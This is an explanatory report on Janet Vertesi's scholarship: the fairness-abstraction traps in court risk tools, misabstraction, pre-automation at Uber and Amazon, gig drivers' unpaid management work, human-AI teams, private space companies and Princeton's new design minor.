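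Developers may have adapted a court's risk assessment tool from software that predicts bad hires. Programmers value reusable code, and in machine learning both problems look like sorting people into classes. But an employer who wrongly passes a weak applicant wastes an interview, while a court that wrongly labels someone risky may keep that person in jail. A definition of fairness that suits the employer, or even a court in a neighbouring county, may therefore be wrong for this court. Selbst and colleagues call this problem the portability trap.

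The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. One difficulty is that formulas conflict, as they did in a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Journalists at ProPublica called it unfair because its error rates differed between racial groups, while its maker called it fair because it was equally accurate for each.

A made-up example shows how both can be right. In one group of 100 defendants, 50 would miss court, and in another group of 100, 20 would. In each group, the tool flags 60 percent of those who would miss court, and 60 percent of the people it flags would miss it. In the first group it flags 50 people, including 20 of the 50 who would have turned up, or 40 percent. In the second it flags 20 people, including 8 of the 80 who would have turned up, or 10 percent. Flags are equally accurate in both groups, but a defendant who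 would have turned up is four times as likely to be flagged in the first. As long as the groups differ in how often they miss court, no imperfect tool can equalise all three rates, and which rate matters most is not a mathematical question.

Fairness also depends on procedure. Firing a worker because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. A defendant may care less about error rates than about whether her lawyer can challenge the score. Because people continue to disagree about what fairness requires, designers who write one definition into code favor one side of that dispute.

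The ripple effect trap is overlooking how the tool may change the court that uses it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they resent a private company's influence. Defendants who learn that the questionnaire asks about friends with arrest records may start to lie, so their scores would be based on false answers. The tool's purpose can also change, for example if a county adopts it to reduce the jail population and then elects a government that uses it to jail more people.

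The solutionism trap is to assume that the court needs a tool at all. A team that starts from the technology and gradually adds context has no occasion to question that assumption. A missed hearing may be mainly a sign of poverty, and releasing most people charged with non-violent crimes might reduce detention without any prediction.

### What the designers should do

The paper's main remedy is a procedure that takes the traps in roughly reverse order. The designers of the court's tool would first compare it with the judges' existing practice and with possible changes in policy. If they still thought the tool was the best option, or if the law required one, they would run a pilot study to see how judges reacted to the scores. They would give defence lawyers a formal way to contest a result, and check that any borrowed code suited the court. Finally, they would state whether they were promising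 fair scores or fair detention decisions. They could stop at any stage, and would have to publish the limits they found.

Selbst and colleagues take the ideas behind these steps from STS, the field in which Vertesi trained. They borrow the term "heterogeneous engineering", the practice of planning for people and machines together, from the sociologist John Law. A mobile phone, for example, needs companies and regulators as well as batteries and satellites. Selbst and colleagues also draw on Madeleine Akrich's research to warn about portability. French engineers designed generators and light bulbs for West Africa with the wrong assumptions about how villagers would share and pay for electricity, and the equipment failed there.

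Law and Akrich both belong to actor-network theory, an approach associated with Bruno Latour that treats people and things as parts of the same networks. Venkatasubramanian credits Vertesi with teaching it to him. In CNTR's *Participatory design, human-AI systems, and imaginaries*, a December 2025 post about her talk on human-AI teams, he jokes that because of her he can say "Latour" and "almost know what I'm saying". She therefore likely brought some of these ideas to the collaboration, though the remark doesn't show who wrote which pages, and the argument belongs to all five authors.

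The advice is clearest about what designers should stop doing. Selbst and colleagues admit that including every person and institution around a tool would defeat the purpose of abstraction. They suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social one. But a court contains many social elements, so a designer who included the judge could still leave out the defence lawyer.

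### Misabstraction

De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, take up this problem of what to include. They accept the five traps but deny that abstraction is mainly a habit of programmers. Any large organisation depends on it, because a caseworker and a data scientist can't each know everything the other knows. They therefore object to "misabstraction", a description that leaves out something critical and causes trouble when people use the resulting system. Their disagreement with Selbst and colleagues, who had also called abstraction essential, is smaller than it may sound.

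De Troya and colleagues add practical detail by dividing the 2019 paper's single sociotechnical frame around the algorithm and its data into three levels: the people who operate a system, the organisation that manages it, and the laws and norms that govern both. For each level, and for the algorithm itself, an analyst asks what the designers never learned about the place where the system is used and what could go wrong as a result.

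They tried this on a tender from the Dutch public employment service for software to match jobseekers with vacancies. The tender contained no standard for judging how good the matches were, so a supplier could deliver a system that worked badly, or worked worse for some groups, and still meet the requirements. Caseworkers could send feedback on the results, but the tender didn't require the software to explain its matches. It provided no complaints procedure for jobseekers. It covered security and data protection law in detail, but didn't mention anti-discrimination law.

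The case shows a weakness in the advice to consider the social context. The tender's writers had considered it, specifying both technical and social parts of the system, but they still missed something at every level. De Troya and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst using the new method can overlook the same things. They also couldn't show that any of the gaps had harmed a jobseeker, because nobody had yet built the system and the employment service may already have had a complaints office that the tender didn't mention.

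## Automation, human-AI teams and design teaching since 2020

Vertesi next studied drivers who carry parcels and passengers under instructions from a smartphone app. They were in a weaker position than the NASA scientists in her earlier research, who had no reason to fear that a rover would take their jobs.

### Hiring drivers while building their replacements

In *Pre-Automation*, which appeared in January 2021, Vertesi, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) tried to explain why Uber and Amazon were recruiting so many drivers while spending heavily on machines that could replace them. All five authors, including Adam Goldstein and Diana Enriquez, were in Princeton's sociology department. Researchers had mostly treated gig work, in which people who are not employees get separate jobs through an app, as a lasting new kind of employment. Vertesi and colleagues suggested that some firms saw it as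 a stage on the way to automation. In the strategy they call pre-automation, a firm builds up a large outsourced workforce to capture a market while developing its own machines to take over the work.

The strategy makes sense only if the firm hopes for a monopoly. A ride-hailing company can spend heavily on discounts and lobbying until people expect a car at the press of a button, but its drivers can switch to a rival's app at any moment. Owning driverless cars would remove that risk. Travis Kalanick, Uber's founder, said in 2016 that winning the race to put such cars on the road was "existential" for the business. Until the cars are ready, human drivers enlarge the network and get customers used to it. They also buy or lease their vehicles, so they bear the loss if driverless cars replace them, and every trip gives the company's engineers more data on routes and obstacles.

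Uber hired fifty driverless-car researchers from Carnegie Mellon University in early 2015. It filed nineteen patents on autonomous vehicles that year and more than fifty the next. In 2016 it projected internally that there would be between 13,000 and 75,000 driverless taxis by 2019. By 2017 autonomous-vehicle patents, including those it had bought, made up over 40 percent of its patent holdings. Uber spent $457 million on its driverless-car effort in 2018.

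Amazon applied for its first three drone delivery patents in the spring of 2014. That October it bought a warehouse in central Manhattan, and two months later couriers were leaving it on foot to deliver orders within two hours. Between August and December the company filed for 30 more drone patents. It then added Flex, which uses people delivering in their own cars, and in 2018 a programme for small businesses that each run 10 to 40 vans. By late 2019 these channels reportedly carried about half of Amazon's parcels. The same executive ran both the van programme and the work on automated delivery vehicles.

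Vertesi and colleagues also looked for traces of the strategy in official labour statistics. The number of American parcel delivery establishments grew by about 1,500 between the launch of the van programme and early 2020, close to the 1,300 new businesses Amazon took credit for. In the taxi and limousine industry, the average weekly wage rose from around $500 to a peak of nearly $1,700 between 2015 and 2019. The researchers attribute the rise to highly paid technology workers, who are counted in the same industry as taxi drivers. That is plausible, but an engineer who worked on Uber's ordinary app would raise the average as much as one who worked on driverless cars. The wage figures therefore suggest that technology companies had moved into the industry, but are little evidence of what they planned to do there.

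Neither Uber nor Amazon lets sociologists in, so Vertesi and colleagues had to infer strategy from public records and timing. Their evidence is stronger for Uber, which told investors that driverless vehicles would be an important part of its business. Automated delivery accounted for only about 7 percent of Amazon's approved patents from 2014 to 2017, and a company that size runs many unrelated projects.

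The drivers rarely connected self-driving cars with their own work. The team interviewed 41 workers, 20 at Amazon and 21 at Uber or Lyft. After several questions about the job, the interviewers asked, "Do you worry about self-driving cars?" Most people answered as if they might buy one, and talked about safety. Only two described, with a lot of swearing, a plan to replace drivers. Vertesi and colleagues attribute this to the arm's-length relationship between a platform and its contractors. The wording may also have contributed, since the question didn't mention jobs and could reasonably make someone think of crashes.

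Vertesi and colleagues say they are not predicting whether the machines will succeed. Before the article appeared, Amazon had laid off drone staff and handed development to outside firms, and Uber had sold its driverless-car division, keeping a 23 percent stake. But Amazon had also bought Zoox, a driverless-taxi company. Vertesi and colleagues describe firms keeping their options open in a pandemic. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the theory fits both buying and selling a driverless-car company.

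Amazon began delivering by drone in California and Texas in 2022, and its subsidiary Zoox opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Las Vegas in 2025. Uber offered driverless rides in Austin and Atlanta that year through the network its drivers had built, but Waymo, Google's sister company, supplied the cars. Amazon has therefore stayed closer than Uber to pre-automation as Vertesi and colleagues define it, because it designs its own machines.

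### The missing manager

*The Ghost of Middle Management* (Vertesi and Enriquez, 2025) examines what happens to a manager's work when a company uses software instead of managers from the start. Such companies still relied on human drivers in 2020 but had never had human managers to supervise them.

Sociologists usually compare gig work to a factory, with the app as a foreman who times and watches everyone. Vertesi and Enriquez accept the comparison but think it leaves out half of the history, that of the office. American firms had 18 administrators for every 100 workers in 1929 and 30 by 1970. In the 1990s investors pressed firms to cut administrators, and the people who remained had to settle problems on the spot and coordinate with one another directly. Vertesi and Enriquez call this kind of work "situated management" because it depends on judging the circumstances. The resulting "flat"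 firm was also one of the models for the rover mission.

Gig companies automated the management tasks that software can do, such as assigning trips and recording late deliveries, and made no provision for the others. Vertesi and Enriquez call this "automation by omission". Drivers do the remaining tasks without pay because parcels would not arrive otherwise.

Their examples come from interviews that Enriquez conducted in 2019 with forty drivers for Amazon Flex, Uber and Lyft, probably the same set she and her colleagues used for the earlier article. One driver spent "four or five hours every morning" trying to get a shift because Amazon released shifts at random times. Others paid outside services to grab shifts for them, in effect hiring a scheduler. Drivers weighed rental fees and petrol against likely fares, one in elaborate spreadsheets. They took screenshots to prove that they had made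 deliveries in places with no signal.

Drivers also had to train one another. They found the companies' videos and tips vague or obvious, and turned to online groups to learn how to earn more. Members also helped when someone's map failed mid-route or the company sent a termination email, and they shared the phone number of a customer service agent who would answer a real question.

In a flat office, an employee who bends a rule to get the job done may be praised for initiative. A delivery driver who takes another road because a bridge is washed out shows similar initiative. But if she misses the deadline, the app can penalise her, and she has no manager to whom she can explain the delay. Vertesi and Enriquez describe the gig firm as a "heterarchy", the sociologist David Stark's term for an organisation that judges people by several standards at once. This helps explain why drivers call the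 same job both liberating and oppressive.

The interviews are good evidence of what drivers do, but they don't show whether a manager ought to be doing it. Self-employed cab drivers have always chosen their hours and looked after their cars, and few people would call them unpaid middle managers. Much of this work is the ordinary overhead of a small business if gig drivers are independent, but it is free labour for the company if they are employees in all but name. Lawyers have argued for years over which they are, and forty interviews can't settle it. The argument is most convincing where the company creates the extra work, as it does by releasing shifts at random. Vertesi and Enriquez present the article as a contribution to theory and use the quotations as illustrations, so they don't estimate how many unpaid hours a typical driver works.

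### Against the "replacement myth"

Vertesi had meanwhile been telling a wider audience that companies could use intelligent machines differently. In *The robot that NASA sent to Mars shows the solution*, Vertesi (2023) attacks what she calls the "replacement myth", the belief that machines can and will take people's places. She thinks the myth distorts even systems in which people and machines work side by side. Designers who see such a system as a step towards full automation tend to leave people with "ghost work", such as labelling images for a program that the designers hope will soon work without the labels.

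Vertesi would rather have designers begin with what people can't do. Nobody can stand on Mars, and a person who did would see dim, dusty red ground, so engineers gave the rovers filters for infrared light. The rovers' software finds safe paths and suggests things to photograph, but the scientific findings still come from the team's discussions. Because the software needs data about terrain, it avoids many of the privacy and bias problems that arise when companies collect data about people. She adds that working with a machine every day can make people care about it. She saw engineers in tears when dust storms threatened Spirit and Opportunity.

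She suggests that on Earth, scriptwriters might use a program to look up dialogue, and artists might write or curate their own algorithms and keep the credit for their work. In these examples, people remain in charge of the result. She treats pundits' warnings about "killer robots bent on human extinction" as another form of the replacement myth, and does not assess the risk itself.

The essay is better at showing that another arrangement is possible than at explaining why a company would choose it. The rovers didn't replace geologists already working on Mars, so NASA never had to choose between keeping people and saving their wages. Vertesi asserts that automation doesn't cut costs and instead widens inequality, because firms drop low-paid workers and pay more to the well-paid ones who stay. But a firm might accept that outcome, or expect to do better than its predecessors. Her research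 on Uber describes investors who put up large sums because they expected machines to be cheaper than drivers. An employer who shares that expectation would need a stronger reason to change course than the example of the rovers.

### Ten provocations and an objection

On 21 November 2025 Vertesi developed the NASA comparison in an online talk for the University of Maryland, billed in its title as "ten provocations" for people who study or build human-AI teams. According to the abstract in UMD's *OTTRS Speaker Series* (2025), a team's structure and culture will matter for work with AI as they did on the rover and Cassini missions. Anyone who wants to improve such a team should therefore look at its organisation as well as its software.

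Suresh Venkatasubramanian, her co-author on the 2019 fairness paper, described other points she made in his post for CNTR, a research centre at Brown University. One is that people almost always picture AI as one assistant talking to one user. Vertesi had made a similar complaint to robotics researchers in 2019, and she now asked her audience to imagine what a whole team would need from a machine. Another is that NASA's engineers build a machine for a particular mission and for the people who will run it. Venkatasubramanian valued this concrete example because he was helping to set up an institute on AI assistants whose research would include mental health care. He had often heard that patients and therapists should help design such tools, but he had heard much less about how they could do it.

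He also wondered whether NASA's teams had adapted to scarcity, in which case their habits would not carry over to a tool that anyone can use at any time. A spacecraft is rare and expensive, and a command takes a long time to reach it. "None of these things are true for (say) LLMs," he wrote, referring to the large language models behind chatbots.

Vertesi's research answers part of this. The Cassini scientists shared one distant spacecraft and the rover team shared two rovers, and neither group had enough time on its machines. Yet the Cassini scientists bargained, while the rover team talked until everyone agreed, so scarcity alone can't have dictated either method. It may still explain why they needed a method at all. Two scientists who want to point the same camera in different directions have to reach a decision, whereas two colleagues with a chatbot can each ask their own question and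 never find out that they disagree. Machine time was scarce on every mission Vertesi has studied, so her fieldwork can't show whether a team would keep up such habits if its machine were cheap and always available. A study of a group that shares a language model over several years would be a better test.

### Space as the new railroad

Vertesi is much less comfortable with the private companies now building rockets and satellite networks than with public missions such as the rover and Cassini. *In the Twenty-first Century, Space is the New Railroad for Billionaire Ambitions* (Vertesi, 2026), published in March, compares Elon Musk's SpaceX and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin with the railroads and utilities of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Andrew Carnegie owned the mines and mills that supplied steel for the rails. General Electric bought shares in local power companies and sold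 household appliances that ran on their electricity. In each case the owners could profit twice, and governments were slow to respond. Vertesi suspects that Musk and Bezos care less about planets than about the "pipes", the launches and satellites on which other businesses and governments will depend.

She says international law makes this easier. When countries on the equator claimed the orbits above their territory, the United States favoured treaties that kept space open to all, which in practice meant anyone who could afford to get there. She cites Musk's decisions to switch Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, on or off in Ukraine as a sign of how much power one owner can have. She thinks competition law is poorly prepared for such companies, because regulators look for a single monopolist in one industry, but Musk and Bezos also own media businesses, and investors link firms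 that look like rivals. She sees a similar problem in the data centres that support AI.

The argument resembles that of *Pre-Automation*, which also compared platforms to the railroads and described firms that accept years of losses in the hope of controlling a network. That article drew on patents and labour statistics. In this short opinion piece, Vertesi gives no figures on prices or market shares to show that SpaceX or Blue Origin is already charging like a railroad baron. She acknowledges that private companies achieved something "tremendous" in bringing launches back to the United States. She asks for regulation that covers whole networks of companies, but does not say which law should change first. Her strongest point is that governments found it hard to make railroads and utilities accountable after private owners had built them.

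### Teaching design at the Keller Center

In 2016 Vertesi urged STS scholars to build alternatives as well as criticise, and her current job involves teaching undergraduates to do the same. She is associate director of the Keller Center, which teaches design, entrepreneurship, and technology and society in Princeton's engineering school. According to the centre, the post was new and her task was to build up the design programme. She had worked with the centre since 2010 through its certificate in technology and society. She became associate director in about March 2025, judging by *Layoffs, Restructuring Affect University's Keller Center As Part of Long-term Vision* (Hersh 2026), and her author's note in *The Ghost of Middle Management* lists the title that May.

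Hersh reports that in March 2026 the engineering dean told faculty the Keller Center would lay off its entire staff to secure its finances. The cuts did not affect faculty positions or courses, and the center's *People* page still lists Vertesi as associate director. On 11 May, days after the layoffs took effect, Princeton's faculty approved the center's proposal for a minor in design, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Faculty approve new design minor, quantitative economics track at faculty meeting* (2026).

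Students in any major can take the minor. They start with an introductory course and later study the history and theory of design, from the Bauhaus to Afrofuturism. They choose two electives from a list of more than 40, join a team that works with a community organisation, and finish with their own project. The proposal described the programme as "deliberative change", which combines criticism with practical intervention, and distinguished it from "design thinking", a popular method for solving problems in structured steps. A student trained this way should examine the problem before choosing a product. Selbst, Vertesi and their co-authors had given similar advice to designers of court software, telling them to ask whether the court needed a tool.

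Gary Smith, a computer scientist and recent graduate who took several of the centre's design courses before joining the design software company Figma, thinks AI has made that skill more valuable. In Princeton Engineering's *New Minor in Design prepares students to ‘build what matters’*, he said that technology firms are now held back less by the cost of developing a product than by deciding what to build.

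Keller Center's *Design Courses* lists Vertesi's course, Critical Design Studio, for fall 2025 but not for fall 2026. However, the centre includes critical design among the minor's project courses, as an approach that challenges students' assumptions about a problem. The card game that students tested at CITP came from Critical Design Studio. They designed it to help players take more control of their personal data online. Chloe Chan, an economics major in the group, said that people usually learn about privacy in the abstract, and that the team wanted players to "see, feel, and react to" it.
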